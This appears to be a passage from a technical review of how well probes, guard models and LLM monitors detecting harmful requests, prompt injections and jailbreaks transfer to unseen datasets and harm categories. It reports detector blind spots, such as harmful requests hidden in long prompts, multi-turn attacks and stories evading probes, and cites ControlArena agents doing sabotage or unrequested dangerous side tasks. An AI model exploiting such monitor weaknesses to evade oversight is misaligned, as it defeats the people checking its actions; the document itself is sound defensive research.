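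In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight chat models to separate AdvBench and HarmBench requests from Dolly and Alpaca prompts. AUROC was at least 0.998 on new prompts from the same four datasets, even when harmful and harmless requests were paired by word count. It fell to between 0.83 and 0.96 on harmful and ordinary requests from four other datasets, so the near-perfect score partly reflected which datasets the prompts came from. At the original threshold, probes at the last token of the request detected only 27% to 51% of the harmful requests from the new datasets.

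Probes that read the last token of the whole prompt raised that share to 97–99%, but they also flagged 47% to 83% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. Probes that read the last token of the request flagged 1% to 6% of them. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the later position tracks refusal, since chat models tend to refuse these prompts.

The choice of threshold also affected Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B, which caught only 42.8% of HarmBench requests. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) again trained a probe on this model with HarmBench held out, but ranked HarmBench requests against a shared pool of harmless prompts, giving an AUROC of 0.81. So the probe separated HarmBench from harmless prompts less well than it did most other datasets, but far better than the 42.8% suggests.

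A similar experiment on detectors for hidden instructions compared each attack with a clean twin, the same conversation without the injected text. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* reports that standard probes flagged 80% of the clean twins in a typical model, almost as bad as the results on the cleaned prompts. But they ranked attacks above their twins with an AUROC of 0.87. Adding twins and other matched harmless cases to the training data raised this to 0.98, so the activations contained a better signal than the one the probes had learned from the standard training data.

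A badly placed threshold doesn't fully explain the results of Wang and colleagues, however. They report only accuracy, but their Dolly results supply a false-positive rate. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, we can estimate

AUROC ≈ Φ((Φ⁻¹(recall) − Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate)) / √2).

For the Llama-3.1-8B probe trained with BeaverTails, recall on HarmBench was 29% and the false-positive rate on Dolly was 14%, which gives an estimate of about 0.65. For Gemma-3-27B the estimate is 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. No threshold would make these probes useful for telling HarmBench from Dolly.

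Llorente-Saguer separated HarmBench prompts from harmless ones far better by training on AdvBench and Alpaca. AUROC was 0.961 against new Alpaca prompts and 0.979 against XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain alarming words. If the direction mainly detected such words, XSTest should have been harder than Alpaca. This is some evidence that trigger words alone don't explain the result, but phrasing still might, because AdvBench and HarmBench both consist mainly of commands while many XSTest prompts are questions. The probes that failed on HarmBench were also trained on harmful questions rather than harmful commands.

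### Training with alarming words in both classes

XSTest can also be used to train probes, since it pairs types of harmless prompt with harmful prompts that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, using four base models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Each test held out one type of harmless prompt and its harmful counterpart, so the probe couldn't rely on having seen that type's alarming words.

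The probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters. The probes outperformed it in all eight test groups on all four models, by 0.15 to 0.20 on average. At least on XSTest, they must therefore use information beyond these textual cues. But the groups are based on types of ambiguity, such as homonyms, figures of speech and historical events, so holding one out tests whether the probes carry over to new wording more than to new kinds of harm.

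The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, which they were not trained on. Tsatsos tested how well the probes separated its 655 toxic prompts from 1,319 harmless ones that sound harmful. Their AUROCs were 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. The same probes separated the same toxic prompts from ordinary Alpaca instructions with AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.998, so testing only against Alpaca would overstate how well they detect harm.

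At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of the Alpaca instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. Some of these prompts may be mislabeled, since the labels come from OR-Bench's own moderation process, but Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

Setting the threshold on other data didn't help. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, because those had lower scores.

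### Reusing a probe after distillation

That study mainly tested whether a probe still works after a developer replaces the model it was trained on. Tsatsos applied each base model's probe, unchanged, to two models later trained from that base model: the developer's chat model and a distilled model. The AI company DeepSeek had made the distilled model by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples curated with R1, its stronger reasoning model.

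The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and by 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models. Rotations of this size need not make a probe much worse, because in the linear model from the previous section, a probe that is off by an angle θ keeps cos θ of the separation between the two classes. In the distilled Llama model, a newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.930. At 35 degrees, the old probe should keep 82% of the separation, which would give an AUROC of 0.886.

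Its actual score was 0.897. In all four families, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation in the distilled models, slightly more than the angle predicts. Part of the rotation may have been at right angles to the probe's weights, which would not affect the score. Compared with the base models, AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

The rotation also affected directions unrelated to safety. Tsatsos computed 38 of these from labels such as whether a prompt began with "How", and distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts. Fine-tuning may preserve features for wording just as well as features for harm, so a probe that detects only wording could also keep working after a change of model. Such transfer is useful to developers, but it doesn't show whether a probe detects harm or only wording.

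Thresholds were again less stable than rankings. On the distilled models, the unchanged probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful, up from 29% to 42% on the base models, even though AUROC barely changed.

### Dataset shortcuts and the 8 to 16 point gap

With random splits, AUROC was above 0.99 for all four models that Fomin tested on the same collection of harmless prompts and attacks. On held-out datasets, it was lower by 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B, 8.4 for Llama-3.1-8B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B.

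An obvious explanation is that the probes learn to recognise datasets. A classifier could identify the source of a prompt from Llama's raw activations 89% of the time, and from features found by a sparse autoencoder 97% of the time. To find the features that a probe uses as shortcuts, Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full probe, w_j, with its weight after leaving out dataset i, and took the worst case:

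r_j = min_i (w_j without dataset i / w_j).

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.4 when one dataset is missing, its retention r_j is 0.2. Fomin counts features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in Llama, 14 were shortcuts by this measure. One feature kept 3% of its weight when one dataset was missing.

If these features caused the gap, deleting them should have improved the scores on held-out datasets, but AUROC changed by just 0.1 point. David and Fomin later described this as showing that such shortcuts do not causally account for the gap. The original paper is more cautious. It suggests that other features made up for the missing ones, so it does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. The experiment rules out these 14 features as a sufficient explanation, but the probe could still recognise datasets through hundreds of weaker cues.

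In a broader deletion, Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the datasets from Llama's activations. Average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. On individual datasets, however, accuracy rose by as much as 21 points (LLMail) and fell by as much as 34 (InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools). The directions that identify a dataset therefore overlap with those that help to detect attacks, so a team can't simply delete them without affecting detection.

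Fomin found that scores varied more within categories of dataset than between them. Held-out accuracy was 90.8% on AdvBench, more than twice that on HarmBench, although both contain direct harmful requests. Accuracy differed by 23 points between the two jailbreak datasets and by up to 36 points among those for indirect injection.

### Separating a new category from a new source

The linear model can also show why a change of dataset is so hard to interpret. Let harmful text in category k from source s differ from the harmless text by

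a·u + b·v_k + c·t_s.

The direction t_s represents the style of source s and is at a right angle to the other directions, and c is its strength. The harmless text comes from elsewhere and doesn't share this style. The team trains its probe on fraud requests from source A, so the probe's direction is a·u + b·v_fraud + c·t_A. The table compares a model with strong category-specific directions and no style effect (a = 1, b = 2, c = 0) with one that has a single harm direction and a strong style effect (a = 1, b = 0, c = 2).

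| Test set | Gap between harmful and harmless scores | AUROC, strong category parts | AUROC, strong style effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, source A | a² + b² + c² | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Fraud, source B | a² + b² | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Cyberattacks, source A | a² + c² | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Cyberattacks, source B | a² | 0.62 | 0.62 |

If the team tests only on fraud from source A and cyberattacks from source B, it will see the score fall from 0.94 to 0.62 whether the model has one harm direction or a separate direction for each category. The team could then mistake the fall for evidence of separate directions. A good score on cyberattacks from source A could be equally misleading, because a probe can get it from style alone.

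Most of the failures on new datasets are hard to interpret because several things change at once. HarmBench differs from BeaverTails in its authors, sentence form and mix of harms, but the two share many subjects, including weapons and drugs. Wang and colleagues' low scores are therefore poor evidence that each category has its own subspace. The high scores for probes trained on AdvBench and tested on HarmBench are also weak evidence for a shared harm axis, because the two datasets are so similar.

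The objection is weaker against studies that match the wording. Park and colleagues used matched pairs, so sentence structure can't easily explain the category-specific signals they found for hate speech and adult content. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, go further and build minimal pairs, because in many public safety datasets the words alone are enough to predict the label.

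The team can check for a source effect without new cyberattack labels by testing its fraud probe on fraud requests from a second source. If AUROC stays at 0.94 on those requests but falls to 0.62 on cyberattacks from the same source, the new category probably caused the drop. If AUROC falls to 0.62 on the new fraud requests too, the team should fix its training data before drawing conclusions about cyberattacks.

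## How labels, training variety and readout change probe transfer

If the team's fraud probe does poorly on cyberattack requests, the model may represent the two harms differently. But the team may also have used too few labels, combined token scores in a way that hides the signal, or read the activations at a poor position. Fomin's probe, for example, did much better on HarmBench when it read a slightly later token of the same prompts. A failed transfer is evidence about the model only if it persists when the team builds the probe differently.

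### Instructions appended to the user's message

David and Fomin appended a short instruction to the user's message and had the probe read the model's activations at the instruction's last token. They then discarded the model's stored computations for the added tokens, so the model's answer to the user stayed the same. The instructions are at most 29 tokens long, so they add little computation.

To find out which part of an instruction helps, they wrote a series of instructions that all begin with "CRITICAL REMINDER". The simplest only states a fact about the ocean. Others ask the model to read the message carefully or to make a decision about it. The rest tell the model to start its answer by classifying the message, as "malicious" or "benign" in one version and as "A" or "B" in another.

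The tests used 13 benchmarks, nine with malicious prompts, including direct requests, jailbreaks and hidden instructions, and four with only ordinary chats. David and Fomin left out one dataset at a time and ranked its malicious prompts against the same harmless pool each time. The table shows how much each instruction changed the average AUROC of a logistic probe, in points out of 100.

| Appended text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
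|---|---|---|---|
| Fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Make a decision | +2.14 | −0.25 | +0.41 |
| Classify by grammar | +2.00 | +0.85 | +2.33 |
| Classify by length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

The meaningless labels worked about as well as the meaningful ones, so the better ranking doesn't come from naming harm. The gains were largest where the probe had been weakest. On Llama, the malicious/benign instruction raised AUROC from 0.81 to 0.91 on HarmBench but only from 0.98 to just under 1 on AdvBench. There were also some large losses that don't show up in the averages. Asking Llama to read carefully helped on HarmBench, but on Mosscap, a set of prompt injections, it lowered AUROC from 0.83 to 0.63.

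Meaningful labels mattered at a strict threshold of 1% false positives. On Llama, the malicious/benign instruction raised the share of attacks caught by 19.6 percentage points, while the A/B instruction lowered it by 8.4. Without an instruction, the Llama probe caught 24.2% of HarmBench requests. It caught 44.8% with the malicious/benign instruction and 4.5% with the A/B one.

### Scattered directions in Gemma

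To see why the instructions help, David and Fomin computed a mean-difference direction from all but one attack source and tested it on the omitted source. In Gemma, appending text raised AUROC from 0.74 to about 0.93. The average cosine between the directions for different sources was only 0.18 without appended text, but 0.90 with an instruction to classify. There was little room for improvement in Llama and Qwen, because their directions already transferred with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.96 without appended text.

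There are two possible explanations for this result besides a shared harm axis. Appending any text, even the fact about the ocean, raised Gemma's score to about 0.93, so much of the improvement may come from reading a later token. Zhao and colleagues found that later tokens track refusal more than harmfulness, and Reblitz-Richardson found that activations just before the answer vary in few dimensions, which makes high cosine similarities more likely. The sources may therefore share a refusal direction. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects actual harmfulness.

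The shared harmless pool could also account for some of the alignment. The earlier calculation, for unrelated categories with one harmless set, gave a cosine of r² / (1 + r²), where r is the length of the average harmless activation. A cosine of 0.18 corresponds to r = 0.47 and one of 0.90 to r = 3. The appended text could therefore produce the same rise by increasing r about sixfold, even if the attacks had nothing else in common.

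### Does the instruction reveal the axis or create it?

The appended text contains no information about the user's request, so anything the probe detects about the request in that text must come from the request itself. The probe could be detecting a judgement the model had already made and carried forward, or one it made only because of the instruction.

Gemma's results suggest that most of the signal was present without the appended text, which mainly made it easier to find. Without that text, the logistic probe averaged 0.917 on the nine held-out datasets, compared with 0.74 for the mean-difference direction. Adding the malicious/benign instruction raised the logistic probe's average only to 0.949. A logistic probe can give less weight to noisy directions, so it may have found a signal that the mean-difference direction missed.

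Llama's results suggest that the instruction also changes what the model computes. Adding the fact about the ocean did not improve its ranking, while the A/B instruction added 3.6 points, so a later position alone can't explain the gain. David and Fomin suggest that being asked to classify might make every property of a message easier to read, or might trigger the safety judgement that the model learned in training. They propose testing the same instruction with a probe for something unrelated to safety, such as the type of task. One could also train a probe on activations with the instruction and test it on activations without the instruction. If the probe still worked, the direction must already be present without the instruction.

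Whether the instruction reveals or creates the axis matters a great deal for the dispute over how models represent harm, though not for the team's detector, as long as the probe works. An axis that appears only when the model is given the instruction would show that the model can apply one standard to many attacks, but not that it normally represents them along one direction.

Neither result covers a new category of harm, because the training data still included similar requests from AdvBench when HarmBench was the test set. To learn whether an instruction helps with cyberattacks, the team would have to train only on fraud and hate speech, once with the instruction and once without it.

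### Minimal pairs from public requests

The team could also collect more labels for the categories it already has. To measure the effect of extra labels, Wu and Wei built six datasets of minimal pairs, each with at least a million training examples. Public datasets were unsuitable because a classifier using only words and word pairs had AUROCs of 0.70 to 1.00 on 14 of them.

For the general-harm dataset, Anthropic's model Claude rewrote requests from 31 public sources as a real person might type them and wrote a harmless counterpart to each. In one pair, the harmful request is about which printer can make passable "twenty pound" notes at home, and the harmless one is about "stage money" notes. A program tracked words that appeared too often in either the harmful or the harmless requests, so that later pairs could use them in the other kind.

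The median pair differs by seven words, and some cues remained even after a final round of edits. Among about 520,000 pairs, "never" appeared only on the harmful side in 7,377 more pairs than only on the harmless side. The pairs are still far more balanced than a comparison between AdvBench and Alpaca.

Two other datasets put the same pairs inside jailbreaks or data that an assistant reads, and another two concern true and false statements. The sixth, on policy violation, is the most relevant to harm categories. In it, the same text appears with a rule it breaks and with a rule it doesn't. For example, a conversation about hacking an ex-partner's account appears with a rule on cybercrime and with a rule on physical harm.

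The text is equally harmful both times, so a probe that detected only general harm would have an AUROC of 0.5. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a probe reached 0.90 with about 220,000 labels. The activations must therefore contain information about which kind of harm a text involves. But a probe could reach that score by matching the subject of the text to the subject of the rule, so this doesn't show that each category has its own harm signal.

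### Two scaling laws for probe error

Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and between 32 and one million labels. They measured the error E = 1 − AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfect ranking. With plenty of labels, the error follows

E(N) = A · N^(−α),

where N is the number of parameters in billions. With D labels, it is

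E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N).

The last fraction is the share of the gap between guessing and the best achievable error that the probe has not yet closed. It is 1 with no labels and one half when D = B/√N, so larger models reach their best score with fewer labels. The constants A, α and B depend on the task, the model family and the type of probe.

For general harm in Qwen2.5, Wu and Wei give A = 0.054, α = 0.412 and B = 112. The 7B model has N = 7.62, so its best achievable error is 0.054 × 7.62^(−0.412), or 0.023. With 1,000 labels, D√N is about 2,760 and the fraction is 112 / 2,872, or 0.039. The predicted error is

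0.023 + (0.5 − 0.023) × 0.039 ≈ 0.042,

which means an AUROC of 0.958. The measured error was about 0.10, more than twice as high.

General harm is one of two tasks on which this formula fits the learning curve poorly. Wu and Wei also give a version in which the error falls more gradually, with the fraction

B^g / (B^g + (D√N)^g).

With B = 53 and g = 0.422, the predicted error is 0.099, almost exactly the measured value. The fit included the 7B model, so this isn't a real forecast. When Wu and Wei used smaller models to predict the next larger model's error, their predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases at the largest number of labels, but in only 47% of cases across all label counts.

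The measured curves show that the last reductions in error take many more labels. On the 7B model, a general-harm probe needed about 920 labels to reach an error of 0.10 and 19,000 to reach 0.05. On the 72B model, it needed only about 120 labels to reach 0.10 and 790 to reach 0.05.

None of these tests leaves out a category of harm. Wu and Wei split the general-harm, jailbreak and injection data by pair and the policy data by text, so the test sets cover the same range of harms as the training sets. The laws for harm therefore describe performance on the training distribution. The team could use them to estimate how many fraud labels it needs to detect fraud, but not to predict how well a probe trained on those labels will detect cyberattacks. On new categories, error may level off at a much higher value, even if the team adds more fraud labels.

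In a study of true and false statements, Wu and Wei held out whole types of fact, such as people's given names. Error on the unseen types still fell as models grew, from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. Larger models might improve transfer between harm categories in the same way, but testing that would require holding out one harm category at a time.

### One token or many, one layer or all

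Wu and Wei compared a probe that reads one layer at the last token with one that reads every layer and scores every token. The second probe, a design from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, smooths the token scores and takes the highest result as the score for the whole text. On Qwen2.5-7B, it has 100,352 weights, compared with 3,584 for the last-token probe.

The all-layer probe has more weights than the last-token probe, so it needs more labels to train. On true and false statements, the last-token probe did better when labels were few. Its largest lead was 0.28 AUROC, with 32 labels on the 72B model. The all-layer probe overtook it at about 10,000 labels on the larger models and 32,000 on the smaller ones. With a million labels, the all-layer probe led by 0.08 on the smallest model and by less than 0.005 on the two largest.

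A probe's performance also depends on which layer it reads. In all seven Qwen2.5 models, the best single layer for telling true from false was 64% to 80% of the way through the network, and its error was 0.018 to 0.085 lower than the last layer's. Wang and colleagues' probes read the last layer in the experiments where they missed most of HarmBench. An earlier layer might have done better, although the best layer for truth may not be the best for harm. A more complex probe on the same layer did no better on average.

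A detector that scores every token also has to combine the scores, a step called pooling. Taking the highest score can make it flag a harmless biology lesson because of one alarming term. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that this happens even when the training data contains plenty of harmless text from the same field. They average scores over windows of 16 tokens and then train on the mean of the eight highest windows:

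z = (z̄₁ + z̄₂ + … + z̄₈) / 8.

A second term in training penalises uneven scores in harmless conversations. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so one extreme token can still raise the scores of all eight windows. On chemical and biological weapons, the method caught 35.55% more harmful conversations than strong earlier probes at 1% false positives, even though the baseline AUROC was already 0.974. On shorter conversations from a broader range of high-stakes subjects, it improved on the same baseline by at most 1.1 points.

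He and colleagues also applied probes from ordinary models to copies of those models that had learned to communicate in ciphers, keeping the category of harm the same. The probes detected harmful enciphered conversations with an AUROC of up to 0.9885. If the harmless test conversations were enciphered too, this is good evidence that the probes rely on more than familiar words. If they weren't, the probes might partly be detecting the cipher.

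### Google's probes for cyber misuse

Changes in pooling had an even larger effect in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind built detectors for harmful cyber requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained these mainly on short prompts, with 1,928 attacks, 1,206 harmless prompts and only 41 multi-turn attacks. The test data included new short attacks, harmful requests hidden in very long prompts full of code, conversations that gradually become malicious, known jailbreaks, and attacks rewritten as stories.

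Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold on separate validation data, with a heavy penalty for false alarms on ordinary prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to classify prompts directly, so it needs no threshold. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed, then its false alarms on long harmless prompts.

| Detector | Short attacks | Long prompts | Multi-turn | Jailbreaks | Stories | False alarms, long prompts |
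|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest token score | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 44.0% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
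| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The mean fails on long prompts because it dilutes the scores of a short harmful request. If a request has 50 tokens that each score 4, and the other tokens in a 900,000-token prompt score 0, the request raises the mean by only 0.0002. A better threshold wouldn't have helped the linear probe much, since its miss and false-alarm rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.56 if the scores are normally distributed.

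An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can still outweigh the harmful request. Using the highest token score avoids this and catches nearly all harmful requests, but long prompts have many more chances to raise a false alarm. If a harmless prompt contained 90,000 separate stretches of code, each with a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, it would have about a 9% chance of raising a false alarm.

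The rolling attention probe is a compromise. It computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens,

v̄_t = Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j,

and uses the highest average as its score. Here v_j is the score of token j and α_j its learned weight, and the sums run over the ten tokens ending at position t. Unlike the ordinary attention probe, it missed few attacks in long prompts, although neither had trained on any. Adding long prompts to the training data of the ordinary attention probe worked equally well but made training 22 times as expensive.

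Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable architecture and varied training data. Their results on long prompts show that either one can fix a particular failure, but no detector did best on every test. The rolling probe still missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks rewritten as stories, which supports the case for needing both.

In their comparison on 12 other tasks, using Gemma-2-9B, the best design also depended on how much the data changed between training and testing. When both sets came from the same distribution, the ordinary attention probe did slightly better than the rolling one. The team should therefore choose a probe using test data that resembles what it expects in use, not just new examples from the training distribution.

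### What the three views can claim

Miss rates on long prompts in Google's tests ranged from 0% to 99%, although every attack concerned cyber misuse. Probes can therefore fail badly even when the harm category stays the same. One probe's failure on cyberattacks is evidence for category-specific directions only if probes using other positions, layers and pooling methods fail too. The policy-violation results suggest that activations distinguish kinds of harm, but not yet that those kinds have separate harm signals.

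In Gemma, transfer looked much worse with a mean-difference direction than with a logistic probe, which supporters of a single harm axis can cite as evidence. They can also cite the good transfer between attack sources in Llama and Qwen, but those sources contain overlapping harms. Even perfect transfer between them wouldn't show that a probe trained only on fraud labels can detect cyberattacks.

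These results also fit the view that harm categories share a core, but they don't test it directly. Google's experiment added long prompts to the training data, which varied the format of the examples but not the kind of harm. This can remove a probe's dependence on short prompts even if all harms share one direction, so the benefit isn't evidence that some parts are specific to a category.

To separate these explanations, the team could train probes of several designs on fraud and hate speech, test them on cyberattacks, and compare each with a probe of the same design trained on the same number of cyberattack labels. If the two probes score equally well in one design, and the cyberattack-trained probe scores no lower than it does in the other designs, then the other designs missed a signal that fraud and hate speech share with cyberattacks. If a clear gap between the two probes remains in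 every design, and the team has matched the wording and source of the data, the case for category-specific parts becomes much stronger.

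## How fine-tuned harm classifiers handle unseen categories

The team could fine-tune a second language model to classify requests instead of attaching a probe to the deployed model. Unlike a probe, this classifier can read instructions, so the team can put a definition of cyberattacks in the prompt next to the user's message and ask whether the message fits it.

The definition changes what a good score on cyberattacks means. A probe relies on the direction it learned from fraud and hate speech, while a classifier with a written policy computes

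P(yes | definition, message).

The underlying model has probably learned from ordinary text what breaking into a network involves, and fine-tuning may only have taught it to compare messages with definitions. It could then recognise cyberattacks without labelled examples of them, even if cyberattacks and fraud shared no harm signal.

### Leaving out topics without a written policy

Classifiers that don't read a policy give a cleaner test of what different kinds of harm have in common. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained a small classifier on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labelled safe or unsafe. They removed all training prompts on four randomly chosen topics and compared the resulting classifier with one trained on the full set. The table shows F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision (the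 share of flagged texts that are harmful) and R is recall (the share of harmful texts that are flagged).

| Topic | Topic in training | Topic left out |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The drop for copyright is larger than it looks. WildGuardMix assigns topics only to unsafe prompts. If each test set contains only unsafe prompts, precision is always 1, and recall for copyright fell from 77% to 45%.

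A shared core with category-specific parts would explain why three topics transferred well and copyright did not, but the three also had closely related topics in the training data, while copyright had none. For example, a separate topic on misinformation that causes material harm remained when disinformation was removed, and cyberattacks remained when fraud was removed. Islam and Surdeanu did not leave out cyberattacks, on which the full classifier had an F1 of 98.9, so their results show only that fraud is easy to detect after training on many other topics, including cyberattacks.

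### From COVID memes to political memes

Scores can fall much further when the source of the data changes too. Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, tested classifiers on memes, which can be harmful because of how a picture and its caption combine. They trained a classifier called ProCap on Harm-C, a set of memes about COVID. On new memes from that set, it had a macro-F1 of 80.8. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless memes, and guessing gives about 50. ProCap scored 47.3 on Facebook Hateful Memes and 49.8 on Harm-P, a set of political memes.

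These datasets differed in subject, source and mix of harms, as well as in the kind of harm. Memes also refer to public figures and events that recur throughout a dataset, and a classifier can memorise these references instead of learning what makes a meme harmful. Like the probe failures on new datasets, this collapse can't be attributed to the change of category alone.

Comparing the new scores with 80.8 also overstates the loss on Facebook Hateful Memes, a dataset so hard that even a version of ProCap trained on it scored 61.2. Training on COVID memes instead lowered the score by 13.9 points, not 33.5. On political memes, it lowered the score by 38.3 points, from the 88.1 that ProCap gets when trained on the target dataset.

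Saha and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model for images and text, on the COVID memes. It scored 64.7 on Facebook Hateful Memes but only 48.9 on political memes. On MuPHI, their own benchmark, fine-tuning raised its score from 47.6 to 74.5. But the model scored 75.6 without fine-tuning when they prompted it to describe the picture and the text separately before judging them together. Fine-tuning may therefore have helped the model use knowledge it already had, without teaching it anything about harm.

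### Llama Guard and written policies

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) introduced guard models that take their policy as input at test time. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B on about three quarters of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Each input contains a conversation and a list of forbidden categories with descriptions. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe", followed by any categories violated, and the probability of the first word serves as the score.

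Inan and colleagues altered some training examples to make the model follow the list of harm categories it is given. In some examples, they removed random categories that the text did not violate from the list. In others, they removed every category that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe". For example, a request for a bomb is labeled "safe" if the list covers only sexual content. A classifier that relied on one general harm signal would get such examples wrong.

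Llama Guard learned to recognise its own categories from few examples. The whole dataset contained only 166 prompts about weapons and 89 about self-harm, yet the model's AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) was 0.798 for weapons and 0.842 for self-harm. Random guessing would score the share of positive examples. Text from other harm categories counted as negative, so the model could not have reached these scores by detecting harm in general.

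Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on a different policy, using a dataset labelled under OpenAI's moderation rules. With its original list of categories, the model had an AUPRC of 0.837. Giving it OpenAI's category names raised this to 0.847, and adding descriptions and a few examples per category raised it to 0.872, above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own classifier. The written policy therefore improved the score by only 0.035. Llama Guard had also been trained on categories similar to many of OpenAI's, such as hate, violence and self-harm. The test measured only whether the model recognized unsafe text, so naming the wrong category did not count as an error. Performance was lower when Inan and colleagues scored each category separately and counted such errors.

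Guard models' results vary widely on subjects outside their original policy. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models on text about eight domains. The original Llama Guard has no cyber category, only a general one for criminal planning, but it caught 46.7% of harmful cybersecurity texts, with an F1 of 61.9. It caught only 13.5% of harmful texts in finance and 6.4% in law. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 83.5 on cybersecurity but 5.3 on violations of the EU's AI Act. These are not true held-out tests, because each guard has its own training data and policy, but they show that a guard's performance on one subject can be a poor guide to its performance on another.

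### From cyber requests to dangerous agent actions

Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, controlled the training data more closely. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on one of four sets of examples:

- 50,000 synthetic conversations about cyber harm
- 50,000 synthetic conversations about chemical harm
- 25,000 film reviews labelled by sentiment
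- transcripts from ControlArena, in which an AI agent either does its coding task or also does something dangerous that nobody requested

The models were trained to answer a classification question with a single token, 1 or 0, and the training loss covered only that token. The score is P(1) / (P(1) + P(0)). The tests used ControlArena transcripts from environments that none of the models had trained on.

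Training only on cyber harm produced 75% of the improvement that came from training on ControlArena itself. For example, if ControlArena training raised a model's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.90, training on cyber harm would raise it to 0.85. The ControlArena training data came from different environments than the test data. Training on the test environments might improve the model more, which would make cyber harm's share of the improvement smaller than 75%.

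Cyber harm transferred better than chemical harm or film reviews, and not every dataset recovered a large part of the gap. This ranking may not reflect how similar the tasks are in the harm they involve, because cyber conversations are also the closest in subject to the ControlArena transcripts, which are about code and computer systems. The test prompt also describes the dangerous behaviour in detail, including side tasks, sabotage and differences between the user's request and the agent's actions, so the model could compare each transcript with that description.

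Fine-tuning can also improve classification in general. In another test, the models had to spot reasoning about an unrequested maths problem within the reasoning for a biology question. The model trained on film reviews, which have nothing to do with this task, did surprisingly well. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the untrained model's poor calibration, but their measures depend only on ranking, so training on film reviews must have improved the ranking. Changing the wording of a prompt or asking for "yes" and "no" instead of 1 and 0 made no difference to performance after training. The team should therefore include an unrelated task as a control, because only the gain beyond what that task produces could be due to shared harm.

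Training on a related category can still help when there are few labeled examples of the target category. Martin and Roger added cyber conversations to the ControlArena training data, each with its own question, and performance was still improving when cyber examples outnumbered ControlArena examples by 14 to 1.

### When transfer counts as an error

A model trained to recognise cyber harm also began to flag chemical harm and misinformation, even though it was asked only about cyber harm. Martin and Roger call this "overflowing". The same behaviour would have been successful transfer if the model had been asked whether the text was harmful.

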